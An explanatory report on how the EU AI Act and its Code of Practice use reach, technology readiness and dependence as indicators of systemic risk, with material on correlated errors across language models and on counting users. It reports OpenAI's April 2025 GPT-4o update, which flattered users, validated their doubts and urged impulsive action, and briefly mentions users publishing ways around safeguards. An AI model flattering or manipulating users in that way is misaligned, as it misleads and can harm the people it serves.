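# Reach, maturity and other indicators of systemic risk from general-purpose AI models

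## Systemic risk and the indicators named for it

A general-purpose AI model is a computer program that has learned from very large amounts of data to perform a wide range of tasks, and that companies can build into many different products. The best-known examples are the models behind chatbots, any one of which may draft letters, translate, write software and summarise medical records. Much of the concern about such models is over what they can do. A model that could guide a novice through making a pathogen would be dangerous even if only a few dozen people used it. Other harms depend less on ability than on how many people and firms use a model, what they use it for, and whether they could manage without it. A mistake that takes one small firm an afternoon to fix is more serious when thousands of hospitals, banks and public offices make it in the same week because they all use the same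 model.

Nobody can measure systemic risk directly, so regulators and researchers use indicators, measurable quantities that they take as signs of it. The simplest is the number of users. Others are the maturity of the technology (how thoroughly it has been shown to work in a given application) and dependence (how badly users' work would suffer if the model failed or its provider withdrew it). Under the EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, the European Commission considers the number of users, among other factors, when it decides whether a model carries "systemic risk". Early drafts of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary EU rulebook for companies that make such models, also listed maturity.

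### Models, systems and providers

The AI Act distinguishes between models, AI systems and providers. A model is a trained program. An AI system is a product that runs on one or more models, as ChatGPT runs on OpenAI's GPT models. A provider is the company that develops a model or a system and puts it on the market under its own name. Article 2 of the Act, as it stands in the law firm Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), covers providers of both, whether or not they are based in the EU. OpenAI is the provider of its models and of ChatGPT. A start-up that uses an OpenAI model through an API, an interface that lets other software use the model, and sells the result as an assistant for lawyers is the provider of a system only, and the lawyers who buy it may not know which model they are using.

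Anyone counting users has to decide whether to count those of a model, a system or a company. ChatGPT, a particular GPT model and OpenAI as a whole have different sets of users. The same model may be used in thousands of systems, and a system may switch between several models in a day.

The distinction between systems and models also applies to risk. The overview in the European Commission's *AI Act* describes four levels of risk for systems, from minimal to unacceptable. Systemic risk is a separate classification for models. Software that sorts job applications is high-risk, for example, even if it runs on a small model outside the systemic-risk rules, and a spelling aid may be minimal-risk even if it runs on a model with systemic risk.

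### Two meanings of "systemic risk"

The term "systemic risk" is older than the AI Act and is most familiar from finance. One bank's failure can cause losses at the banks that lent to it, lead worried depositors elsewhere to withdraw their money, and leave firms that never dealt with it unable to borrow. The risk is systemic because the failure spreads through the connections between institutions, so the first bank's size and poor management explain only part of the damage.

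The nearest equivalent in the EU's texts on AI is the phrase "single points of failures" in *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues, 2024). The draft lists these failures, which arise when a whole system relies on a few models, among the risks for providers to consider. The corresponding list in the third draft, three months later, omits them but mentions the stability of the financial system.

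Article 3(65) of the AI Act gives "systemic risk" a narrower meaning. The risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models", which Article 3(64) defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either "due to [the models'] reach" or because of actual or foreseeable harm to fundamental rights, health, safety, public security or society at large. Finally, the risk must be able to spread "at scale across the value chain", from the provider of a model through the firms that build on it to the people who use their products.

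The financial meaning of systemic risk therefore starts from connections, while the legal meaning starts from capability. Suppose that every hospital in a country used the same middling model to write discharge letters. A financial supervisor would recognise the pattern as a systemic risk. The Act is harder to apply here, because a middling model has no high-impact capabilities for the risk to be specific to. The recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at the head of the law, do not settle whether such a case qualifies. The European Commission's *Recital 111* begins from the premise that systemic risks result from particularly high capabilities, but then accepts a significant market impact through reach as an alternative ground for classification. The discussion of thresholds covers whether reach alone could be enough to classify a model.

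*Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues, March 2025) adopted a fairly strict reading of systemic risk, cutting its main list down to risks specific to high-impact capabilities. Large-scale discrimination, which had been on the main list in December, moved to an optional one. This harm grows more with a model's spread than with its capabilities. The second draft had described discriminatory patterns passing from one model into many products built on it. Oliver and colleagues explained that other parts of the AI Act and other laws, including data protection law, dealt better with some of the removed risks. *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), from the digital-rights group Center for Democracy & Technology, objected that this reading required a causal link between high-impact capabilities and systemic risk,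 and that the Act's own recitals name bias and loss of privacy as examples.

### Two routes to classification

Under Article 51 of the Act, a model can become a "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk" in two ways. One is to have high-impact capabilities, which the Act presumes if training the model took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). Ten thousand chips, each performing 10^15 operations a second without pause, would take about twelve days to do this many. A provider whose model has high-impact capabilities must notify the Commission, and may argue that the model is an exception.

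The other route is designation, a decision by the Commission about a particular model. The Commission may act on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel, a body of independent experts that the Act set up. It must find that the model has capabilities or an impact equivalent to those of a model on the first route, and it must take into account seven criteria in Annex XIII, which the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, reproduces on its website:

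- (a) the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside the model;
- (b) the quality or size of the training data;
- (c) the amount of computation used in training;
- (d) the kinds of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences;
- (e) results on tests of capability, including autonomy and access to tools;
- (f) whether the model "has a high impact on the internal market due to its reach", an impact that "shall be presumed when it has been made available to" a set number of firms, namely "at least 10 000 registered business users established in the Union";
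- (g) a plain count, "the number of registered end-users".

Five of the seven criteria describe the model itself and two describe its use. The presumption in point (f) has a different legal effect from the one at 10^25 operations. Above 10^25 operations, the Act presumes that a model has the property that makes it a model with systemic risk, and it is classified as one unless the provider can rebut the presumption. At 10,000 registered business users, the Act presumes only that the model has a high impact on the market through its reach. The Commission considers that impact as one of the seven criteria, and Recital 111 calls for an overall assessment of them. Reaching 10,000 business users therefore does not by itself make a model one with systemic risk, and the provider has no duty to report it. The section on business customers covers how to count these users and where the figure came from.

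Under point (g), the Commission must consider how many registered end-users a model has, but the Annex sets no threshold at which that number counts for or against designation. The Annex also assigns no weights to the criteria, so two officials could weigh the same seven facts differently without breaking the rule.

Under Article 55(1), the provider of a classified model must test it, including by trying to make it misbehave, assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware against attack. A provider whose model the Commission has designated can later request a reassessment, giving reasons.

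These provisions have not changed so far. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) contains the text of Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which amended the Act with effect from 27 July 2026. None of its 43 amending points changes Article 51, Article 52, Annex XIII or the definitions of a general-purpose AI model and systemic risk. The Commission keeps its power to change the thresholds of Article 51 and to specify and update the Annex XIII criteria by delegated act. Such an act takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states' governments, objects within three months. Either can extend that period by three months. The Commission could therefore change the figure of 10,000 without a new law.

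No designation based on reach appears to have become public by early December 2026. The case described in Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) concerns incidents at AI laboratories, which have little to do with user numbers. The Commission has made a decision about a widely used chatbot, but under the Digital Services Act, which regulates online services and applies stricter rules to those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Stanciuc (2026), in *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*, reported that ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox came under these stricter rules on 31 August and had until the end of November to comply. The decision is about a service and does not settle whether any model beneath it presents systemic risk under the AI Act. The Digital Services Act also uses the term "systemic risks", but for the harms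 that very large services must assess.

Since July 2026, the AI Office, the Commission's department for AI, has been solely responsible under the AI Act for supervising AI systems that form part of a very large platform or search engine. A user count under the Digital Services Act can therefore determine who supervises a system under the AI Act, but it does not affect how the AI Act classifies the model.

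### What became of the two indicators in the Code of Practice

The Code sets out how providers of models with systemic risk can meet their duties. In a statement on the final text, which the Future of Life Institute also hosts, the drafters name OpenAI's o3 as one of the models of 2025 that it covered. The Code's legal force is modest because, according to the recitals to the 2026 amendments in the version from the Council of the EU (2026), codes of practice create no presumption that a signatory complies with the law. The Code is relevant here because independent experts tried to write down what makes a model's risk systemic, and revised their answer three times in eight months. They had comments from around a thousand stakeholders, according to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025).

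*First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues, 2024) listed user numbers and "technology readiness" among the sources of risk that lie outside the model's own abilities and tendencies. It defined readiness as "how mature a technology is within a given application context", so the same model can be mature for translation but immature for diagnosis. The draft also committed providers to supply "systemic risk indicators" for each source of risk that could lead to harm, so a provider that traced a danger to an unready application would have needed an indicator for it. Wolters Kluwer's *Second and Third drafts of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) gives the publication dates of the drafts. The last row below is the chapter of *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* that Samwald, Bengio and colleagues completed in July 2025.

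| Text | User numbers | Technology readiness | Reach as a characteristic of a risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, 14 November 2024 | Business users and end-users | Listed and defined | Absent, though "model distribution" appears as an origin of risk |
| *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, 19 December 2024 | Unchanged | Unchanged | Present, in wording taken from Article 3(65) |
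| *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, 11 March 2025 | Now with end-users of systems built on the model | Absent | Absent from the list of six characteristics |
| Samwald and colleagues, July 2025 | As in the third draft | Absent | "Reach-dependent" (Appendix 1.2.2) |

The drafters dropped readiness between December 2024 and March 2025. They attached a note on changes to each part of the third draft, but in the note for this part they gave no reason for the change. They wrote only that they had "refined" the section and added descriptions and examples.

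Part of the idea of readiness may have survived under another name. The entry that the final text calls "inappropriate use of the model", which first appeared in March 2025, concerns people who use a model for applications that do not match its capabilities or tendencies. This overlaps with low readiness because in both cases the model may not be fit for its job. But a mismatch is a judgement that the model is wrong for the job, whereas low readiness means that nobody has yet gathered the evidence to tell. The final list of sources is expressly non-exhaustive, so a provider may still consider readiness, though it has no prompt to do so.

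The final text lists three essential characteristics of a systemic risk, all taken from Article 3(65), and six contributing ones. One of the six is "reach-dependent", which describes a risk that increases as more people use the model. A provider may therefore treat growth in use as a reason to take a risk more seriously, but a risk that grows with reach and isn't tied to high-impact capabilities lacks the first essential characteristic. Point 8 of Appendix 1.3.3 also lists user numbers as a source of risk. In addition, a provider can make the extent of user access a trigger for a new, lighter round of testing, and the recitals recommend projecting current adoption rates forward when looking for new risks.

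### Hazard, exposure and vulnerability

These lists group user numbers, readiness and capability together, although they are different kinds of indicator. Researchers who study floods and earthquakes divide risk in a more orderly way, which also works well for AI. In the case of a flood, the hazard is the flood itself, exposure is the people and buildings in its path, and vulnerability is how much damage a given depth of water does to them. A large flood is not a disaster if it crosses an empty plain or runs past a town built on stilts.

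An AI model's capabilities are the hazard, along with tendencies such as making things up, and its reach is the exposure. Its maturity and its users' dependence on it affect vulnerability. Where nobody has tested a model properly in a line of work, its users have had little chance to learn which errors to look for. An outage stops the work altogether if users have given up every other way of doing it.

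Suppose that 50 million people use one model to plan meals and holidays, and 400 hospitals use another to check drug doses. The meal-planning model has far greater reach, but a fault in the hospital model could kill people within a day. The hospital model's 400 business users are only a twenty-fifth of the figure in Annex XIII. Counting users ranks the two models in the wrong order of risk because the count doesn't measure vulnerability.

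The comparison with floods fails in ways that affect measurement. A river does not rise because more people have moved to its banks, but a model that reaches more people also reaches more who want to do harm, so reach adds to the hazard of deliberate misuse as well as to exposure. A mature technology fails less often, which lowers the risk, but people come to depend on it, so the rare failure does more damage. A high maturity score could mean higher or lower risk, and none of the drafts that listed readiness indicates which was intended. For these reasons, it would be a mistake to multiply a model's scores for hazard, exposure and vulnerability and treat the product as a measurement of risk.

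### Three uses of an indicator

People want these indicators for different purposes, and a good indicator for one may be useless for another.

Designation is a yes-or-no decision by the Commission about a single model. It imposes legal duties on the provider, who may contest it. The indicator therefore has to be something that both sides can establish and a court could check, even if it is somewhat crude. A count of registered business users meets this requirement, at least in principle, but technology readiness does not, because a model can be at a different level of readiness for each application. The Commission would have to pick one level or invent an average.

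A provider doesn't need a single number for its own risk assessment. It works through particular scenarios, can use internal data that outsiders never see, and can revise its view every month. In this context, it makes sense to assess readiness separately for each application and to break down users by occupation. The Code lists user numbers in the same context. Its safety chapter applies only to models that the Act already classifies as having systemic risk, so nothing a provider counts under that chapter can bring a new model into the class.

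Public monitoring follows the market as a whole. The first version of the Code was meant to give the AI Office "sufficient visibility into trends" in how companies develop and deploy models, and statistical offices and independent researchers have similar aims. A rise in a monitored figure imposes no duty on anyone, so rough estimates and surveys are good enough if they use the same definitions from year to year. Monitoring can also cover what no single provider can see, such as how many hospitals in a country rely on the same model, or how many apparently competing products would fail at the same time if one company's servers went down.

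## How wide use of one model can harm a whole society

Wide use can turn a model's faults into harm to a whole society in at least three ways. Small faults can add up over millions of conversations. Many organisations that rely on the same model can fail at the same time. A fault can also pass from a model into products whose buyers don't know which model they are using. These call for different measurements, so the designer of an indicator has to decide which of the three to track.

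### Small effects that add up

*General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, describes how harm can accumulate. A chatbot influences which information its users see and how it is presented. Any one conversation changes what a person knows or believes very little, but when millions of people use the same model, these changes can add up to a shift in what a society believes.

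Röttger and colleagues are mostly concerned with biases, which are tendencies to select or frame information in a particular way. A politically biased model might produce arguments against AI regulation whenever the subject came up. Another might use gender stereotypes in the stories it writes, or treat American customs as the norm and serve people from elsewhere slightly less well. They also mention misinformation, such as wrong answers about climate change. A mediocre model can have all these faults, and they cause harm in ordinary use even when no one intends it.

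The arithmetic is simple:

expected cases per week = users × conversations per user per week × fault rate

Suppose that a fault appears in 1 of every 100,000 conversations and that each user has 10 conversations a week. A model with 50,000 users then produces 5 cases a week, and a model with 50 million users produces 5,000. Each user's risk is the same in both cases, about one encounter in 10,000 weeks. With the larger number of users, it is also likely that users will find the fault before the provider does. A provider that tests 10,000 conversations before release has only about a 10% chance of seeing this fault even once, and would need to test about 300,000 for a 95% chance.

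If the same 50 million people used a thousand smaller models with the same fault rate, there would still be 5,000 cases, so that total has little to do with the reach of any one model. The number of models matters more for biases, because biases in different directions partly cancel. If a thousand equally popular models each moved their users' opinions by one point on some scale, in random directions, the average opinion would typically move by about 0.03 points, whereas a single model used by everyone would move it by the full point.

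Faults that hurt people one by one, such as bad medical advice, do not cancel in this way. For these faults, wide use of one model matters because a single change can expose all its users to a new fault at once. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT and made it sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

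OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which tend to favour agreeable answers. Together with other changes, this weakened the signal that had been holding sycophancy in check. The automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers felt it was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and went ahead. It completed the release on Friday 25 April, saw by Sunday that the behaviour was wrong, and on Monday began restoring the old version, which took about another day. The 500 million figure counts weekly users of the whole product, so it is an upper bound on exposure more than a count of people who received bad advice. Neither of OpenAI's accounts includes an estimate of how many people acted on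 what the model told them.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimates that 0.15% of weekly users have conversations that include explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. With more than 800 million weekly users, these shares come to about 1.2 million and 560,000 people, according to *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress*. In a product with 50,000 users, 0.15% would be 75 people.

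These numbers measure how many vulnerable people the product reaches, not how many it harms. Most of these people would have been in distress without ChatGPT, and some may have received good advice from it. OpenAI gave no fault rate for ordinary traffic, meaning the share of such conversations in which the model answers badly. On a set of deliberately difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, the company's automated graders found that 91% of the updated model's answers met its standard, against 77% for the previous version. The estimates of reach are also uncertain, because even an accurate detector may flag many people who do not have a condition this rare. OpenAI warned that its figures could change materially. Wide reach can also be useful, since a correction can spread as quickly as a fault. The same update reduced substandard answers in these conversations by an estimated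 65% in live use.

The best recent measurements of a fault rate concern elections. They come from a test of seven AI products that used questions from Google's autocomplete suggestions. Innovating for the Public Good (2026), the nonprofit that sponsored the test, published the results in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*. NPR reported on the test a week later, the day before the US midterms of November 2026, in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026). In an October sample, 13.9% of answers about voting logistics were outdated or wrong on a stated fact, and 5.9% could have led a voter to miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step. The share of wrong or outdated answers ranged from one in ten for ChatGPT to one in three for Claude, with Copilot at one in four.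 Anthropic, which makes Claude, told NPR that some safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface. The nonprofit replied that it got comparable results on the website.

Other tests produced quite different rates. In *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026) asked six models questions about ten US states in June. They judged that 12% of the answers to ordinary voters' questions could seriously mislead in English, and 18% in Spanish. They had picked states with recent rule changes and lawsuits, where errors are more likely. A Forum AI study, covered in Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026), found at least one factual error in nearly 36% of four chatbots' answers about elections. A fault rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how faults were defined and which subject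 and language were tested.

If 10 million voters each asked one question about how to vote, a rate of 5.9% would give 590,000 potentially misleading answers. *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, 2026) cites a survey in which two in five Americans said they had used AI to look up election information. But none of these tests measured how many people believed a wrong answer, failed to check it and lost their vote.

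Tracking this path requires the number of active users, how much they use the model and for what, and a fault rate for each important subject. The number of registered accounts is a poor substitute for the number of active users, because nobody is using the dormant accounts. Röttger and colleagues assume that regulators will know nothing about the content of conversations, so their proposed count of monthly users does not distinguish questions about polling stations from requests for recipes. The count measures exposure, and the fault rate must be measured separately.

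### Failures that coincide

Suppose 100 firms each have a 1% chance that their AI model fails on a given day. On average, one firm a day is affected, whether the firms use separate models that fail independently or share one model that fails for all of them at once. With separate models, the failures are spread across many days, whereas the shared model fails for all 100 firms on about one day in 100 and for none of them on the other days.

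| | Independent models | One shared model |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of failures | 1 | 1 |
| Chance that no firm fails | 37% | 99% |
| Chance that ten or more fail | about 1 in 13 million | 1% |
| Chance that all 100 fail | practically zero | 1% |

With a shared model, there are more days without failures, but about once every hundred days the model fails at every firm at once. Whether that is worse depends on what the firms do. If they write advertisements, a hundred failures on one day may do little more harm than a hundred failures on separate days. If they are hospitals, patients can go to the hospital next door when one fails, but have nowhere to go when all of them fail. A failure here can be a wrong answer as well as an outage. The section on dependence also discusses outages and withdrawals of models.

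Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that sharing an algorithm can do harm even when the algorithm works as intended. "Monoculture", a term from farming, here means that many decision-makers use the same algorithm. In their model, two firms each want to hire one person from the same pool of candidates. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own human evaluator or with an algorithm that both firms can use. The two human rankings are independent, while the algorithm gives both firms the same ranking. The firms choose in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available. Social welfare is the total value of the two people hired.

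The theorem rests on two conditions:

- If two independent rankings of equal accuracy have different candidates at the top, the top candidate in either ranking is on average better than that ranking's second candidate.
- The firm that chooses second does better, on average, when the firm before it used a less accurate ranking.

When both conditions hold, for any level of human accuracy there is a more accurate algorithm that each firm does better by using, whatever the other firm does. Yet both firms would do better if neither used it. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to Braess's paradox, in which a new road makes everyone's journey slower.

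The proof starts with an algorithm exactly as accurate as a human. If the rival firm uses it, a firm is better off with its own evaluator, because when it chooses second it gets a fresh opinion instead of the runner-up from its rival's list. Now make the algorithm gradually more accurate. At some point the extra accuracy exactly makes up for the lost independence, and the firm no longer cares which it uses. Write U(A) for the expected value of the person a firm hires when it chooses first with the algorithm, and U(AH) for the value when it chooses second with a human, after a rival that used the algorithm. The other combinations follow the same pattern. Since each firm is equally likely to go first or second, the point of indifference is where

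U(A) + U(AA) = U(H) + U(AH).

The left side is also the total value when both firms use the algorithm. If both used humans, the total would be U(H) + U(HH). By the second condition, U(HH) is greater than U(AH), because a human evaluator who chooses first leaves better candidates behind than the algorithm would. Two humans therefore produce more total value than two copies of the algorithm at this level of accuracy. Because these values change smoothly with accuracy, the same is true when the algorithm is very slightly better, even though both firms would then rationally adopt it.

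This result shows only what can happen. A nearly perfect algorithm would beat the humans even if everybody used it. The mechanism also depends on the firms competing for the same candidates, so the theorem does not apply to hospitals that use one model to check drug doses for different patients. Later work suggests that the losses may be modest. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) derives a tight bound on the welfare loss in a related hiring market and concludes that monoculture there seems to pose no grave risk to overall welfare, but it leaves open whether this holds in other models.

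Raghavan has since argued that critics overstate the harms of monoculture (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026, *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*). Critics often fear that an applicant rejected by a shared algorithm will be shut out everywhere. Hedden and Raghavan reply that if 100 people compete for 90 jobs, ten will go without, whether or not the employers share an algorithm. A single algorithm may even make discrimination easier to find, because the results follow directly from one ranking. They accept a different objection, that several independent algorithms together hold more information than one equally good algorithm. Combining them all could recover that information, but Hedden and Raghavan are unsure whether this is possible in practice.

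For language models, much of this depends on whether firms that buy from different companies get independent judgements. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested this by comparing the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions from one public leaderboard, and of 349 models to 12,032 questions from another. For each pair of models, it took the questions that both got wrong and counted how often they picked the same wrong answer. On the first leaderboard they did so 60% of the time on average, compared with a third if they had chosen at random among the wrong answers. On the second, the average was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

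Models from the same company agreed more often, as expected, but so did more accurate models, even when their companies and architectures differed. Buying the best model from each of several suppliers may therefore bring less variety than buying mediocre ones. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the measure is imperfect because some wrong answers are closer to the truth than others, and good models may reasonably choose those. If the answer key is wrong, models that agree on the correct answer would also be counted as sharing an error.

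Kim and colleagues then simulated hiring with 20 models, 60 real CVs and 30 job descriptions. Each firm interviewed the quarter of applicants it ranked highest. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When the firms used a variety of language models, about 20% got none, though some of these people may have been unsuited to the job. In a fuller simulation, each firm could hire only one person and applicants chose among offers. Of the language-model arrangements, firms did worst when they all shared a single model and best when they used the latest model from each company, even though those models' errors were correlated. The applicants who were hired did better under the single model, because the highest-ranked applicants had more offers to choose from.

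Studies in 2026 found similar overlap in other tasks. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models had the right answer, but a majority vote got only 84.3% right, less than the best single model's 90.5%. This supports Hedden and Raghavan's doubt about combining algorithms, at least for simple voting. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) reports that ten copies of one model, trading forecasts in a simulated market, were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. Their market was right 67.6% of the time, no better than one copy alone.

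The most striking figure, from *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), deserves some caution because the way it was calculated can inflate it. The paper compares forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, which come from three rival companies, on 568 questions with known outcomes. It finds that the models' errors correlate at between 0.74 and 0.82, where 1 would be a perfect match. But it defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for all three models. Two forecasters who answered "50%" to every question would therefore have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any misconception about a particular question.

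Other evidence points to more variety. *The ORCA Benchmark* (2025) tested five models on 500 practical calculations and found that their successes and failures overlapped only partly, with correlations of about 0.38 to 0.65. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (2026) found that AI assistants were standardising the style of code, including the use of 42 as the arbitrary default number for starting random sequences, but that approaches to programming problems stayed diverse.

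Even a moderate correlation between failures matters when there are many firms. If *n* firms each fail with probability *p*, and the correlation between any two failures is *ρ*, the variance of the number of failures is *np*(1 − *p*)(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*). For the 100 firms above, the standard deviation, roughly the typical distance from the average, is about 1 if failures are independent and about 10 if all firms share a model. If every firm used a different model but the correlation were 0.4, the standard deviation would still be above 6.

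The useful figures for judging this risk are the share of organisations in one line of work that use the same model, and the correlation between the errors of the different models used there. The total number of users helps little, and a count of suppliers would overstate the variety, because models from different suppliers can make the same errors.

### Faults passed down the value chain

Most organisations use general-purpose models only through products built by other firms. At each step from the provider to the buyer, a fault can reach more people, and those affected know less about where it came from.

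Suppose a model sometimes misreads a decimal comma in a drug dose. One firm builds it into software for writing prescriptions, and another builds it into software for checking them. A hospital that buys both products believes it has two independent safeguards, but the checker is likely to miss the same errors that the first program makes. Customers have few ways of discovering this. Röttger and colleagues observe that regular users often do not know which model they are talking to, let alone which version. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated relationship between a Google model and a model from another company, Writer, yet on one of the leaderboards they studied, the two models gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong.

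A firm that uses a second model to check the work of the first may face the same problem even when the models are truly different. When Kim and colleagues used one model to mark the answers of others, it scored less accurate models too highly because it marked as correct the wrong answers it shared with them. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) adds that similar AI agents, programs that act on a user's behalf, can both miss shared errors and spread them through a network.

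When a widely used model has a fault, the provider's fix may not reach every product built on it. OpenAI first responded to the sycophantic update by changing ChatGPT's system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives in a product. Firms that build their own products on the same model write their own instructions, so such a change does not reach their customers. Protection can also be uneven from the start. De la Fuente and colleagues point out that a model accessed through an API does not necessarily come with the content filters and election safeguards of the provider's own chatbot. However, a careful firm can add its own checks, which may keep a fault from spreading beyond its product.

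Faults can also spread between firms that have no contract with each other. In a Washington Post test of more than 3,000 AI-written voter guides, Schaul and Duncan found that chatbots often made errors because they cited websites with false information, which appeared to have come from AI. A person who consulted two chatbots might have found the same error in both and taken the agreement as confirmation.

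Measuring this path requires knowing how many products contain a model, how many people use those products, and how long a correction takes to reach them. A provider's list of API customers doesn't show how many people each customer serves. A customer may be a single researcher or a company with a million users, so Röttger and colleagues would also collect figures from the firms that run the products.

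### How reach compares with capability

Many people who worry about AI consider these harms secondary. They might say that a biased chatbot is a nuisance, whereas a model that helped someone start a pandemic could kill millions, so regulators with limited staff should concentrate on the second. Röttger and colleagues concede much of this. They write that "reach alone does not plausibly cause catastrophes" and that its risks are probably less severe. They also warn that a criterion based on reach would burden more companies and could leave less attention for the most dangerous capabilities.

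Röttger and colleagues argue that nobody agrees on how likely the catastrophes are, but hundreds of millions of people already use these models, so the harms from wide use are "almost certainly materialising right now". The evidence supports this only in part. The sycophantic update and the voting tests clearly show that the public receives many faulty answers. It is much harder to establish whether political or cultural bias has changed what a society believes, and Röttger and colleagues infer this from wide use without measuring it.

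The concession is also narrower than it seems. Röttger and colleagues considered how many people talk to a model and expressly excluded models in critical settings such as healthcare, infrastructure and finance. If a model failed in many of those settings at once, it could kill people or halt payments, even if it was far from the technological frontier. The claim that reach does not cause catastrophes is therefore more convincing for small effects that add up than for failures that happen at the same time.

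Recital 110 of the AI Act treats systemic risk as increasing with both a model's reach and its capability, and there are good reasons to think that each makes the other more dangerous. For example, suppose that one user in a million wants to misuse the model to carry out a serious attack, and that the model gives each such person a 1% chance of success. With 50,000 users, the chance of at least one success is about 0.05%. With 50 million users, there are about 50 would-be attackers, and the chance is about 39%. If the model were less capable and each attacker's chance were 0.01%, the figure for 50 million users would fall to about 0.5%.

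Wide use also multiplies rare misbehaviour by the model itself. An AI agent that deletes the wrong files once in a million tasks will probably never do so in a small trial, but would do it about ten times a day if people gave it ten million tasks a day. An agent with more powers will do more harm each time. A model with more users also has more people looking for ways around its safeguards, and once one of them publishes a method, the rest can use it. Greater capability may also make simultaneous failures more likely, if more accurate models continue to make more similar mistakes.

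Multiplying by the number of users is less useful when a capability is extremely dangerous. A determined attacker will seek out a model with that capability whether it has a thousand users or a million, as long as anyone can sign up or download it. For such a model, who can get access is a better indicator of risk than how many people already have it.

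## Counting the people who use a model

Röttger and colleagues define a model's reach as the number of people who interact with it directly, by giving it input and getting a response. This includes people who type into a chatbot and developers whose programs send the model requests through an API. They leave out indirect exposure, such as reading an article that the model wrote or having one's email go through an AI spam filter, because otherwise almost every internet user would be within reach of every major model, and the number would be useless to a regulator.

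The restriction makes counting possible, but it excludes some of the people a fault could hurt most. If a hospital's doctors use a model to write discharge letters, the count includes the doctors but not their patients. It also leaves out applicants whom a bank turns down on a model's advice. The definition suits the harm that most concerns Röttger and colleagues, the gradual influence of conversations on what people believe. For a hospital or a bank, counting the patients or the applicants would be more useful.

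### The procedure

Röttger and colleagues would collect figures from every organisation that lets people use a model, whether or not it developed the model. OpenAI would report on ChatGPT, Amazon on the other companies' models it offers through its cloud service, and a start-up on the app it has built on somebody else's model. Röttger and colleagues call these organisations "providers", but this report calls them "operators" because the AI Act uses "provider" more narrowly. Firms that run a model only for their own staff are operators too. The method leaves out individuals who run a copy for themselves and operators with too few users to justify the work of reporting.

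For each model, an operator would take these steps every month:

1. Count the registered users who sent the model more than *N* requests through an app or website during a period *T*.
2. Where people can use the model without registering, count the IP addresses (the numbers that identify internet connections) that sent more than *N* requests.
3. Count the API accounts that sent more than *N* requests.
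4. Send the three numbers to the regulator in a file with one line for each model.

The regulator would then add up all the operators' numbers for each model and month.

Röttger and colleagues chose API accounts over API keys (the codes programs use to identify themselves) because one customer can create many keys and a key isn't tied to a particular model. One account may stand for all the users of an app, so the app's operator also has to report.

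IP addresses are less reliable than registered accounts for counting users. Röttger and colleagues mention that one person may use several addresses, which makes the count too high. The count can also be too low, because everyone in an office or a university may share one address.

### Downloads, search volume and surveys

Only operators know how many people use their models, and a regulator might prefer not to depend on their figures. (The section on collecting data covers how to audit those figures.) Röttger and colleagues considered several public substitutes, including downloads of open-weight models from the website Hugging Face, Google searches for a model's name, and mentions on social media. They rejected all of these because none shows how many people used a model in a given month, how many of those people were in the EU, or when the number later fell. Some are also easy to manipulate,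 and closed models have no downloads to count.

These objections are sound if the aim is to compare a number with a threshold. One download may supply a server with a million users, while an automated system may download the same file every night for a product that nobody uses. Searches for "ChatGPT" don't show which model answered. But when people run an open-weight model on their own computers, there is no operator to file a report, and downloads are among the few traces of this use. Röttger and colleagues expect private use to add little to counts in the millions, but offer no measurements to support this.

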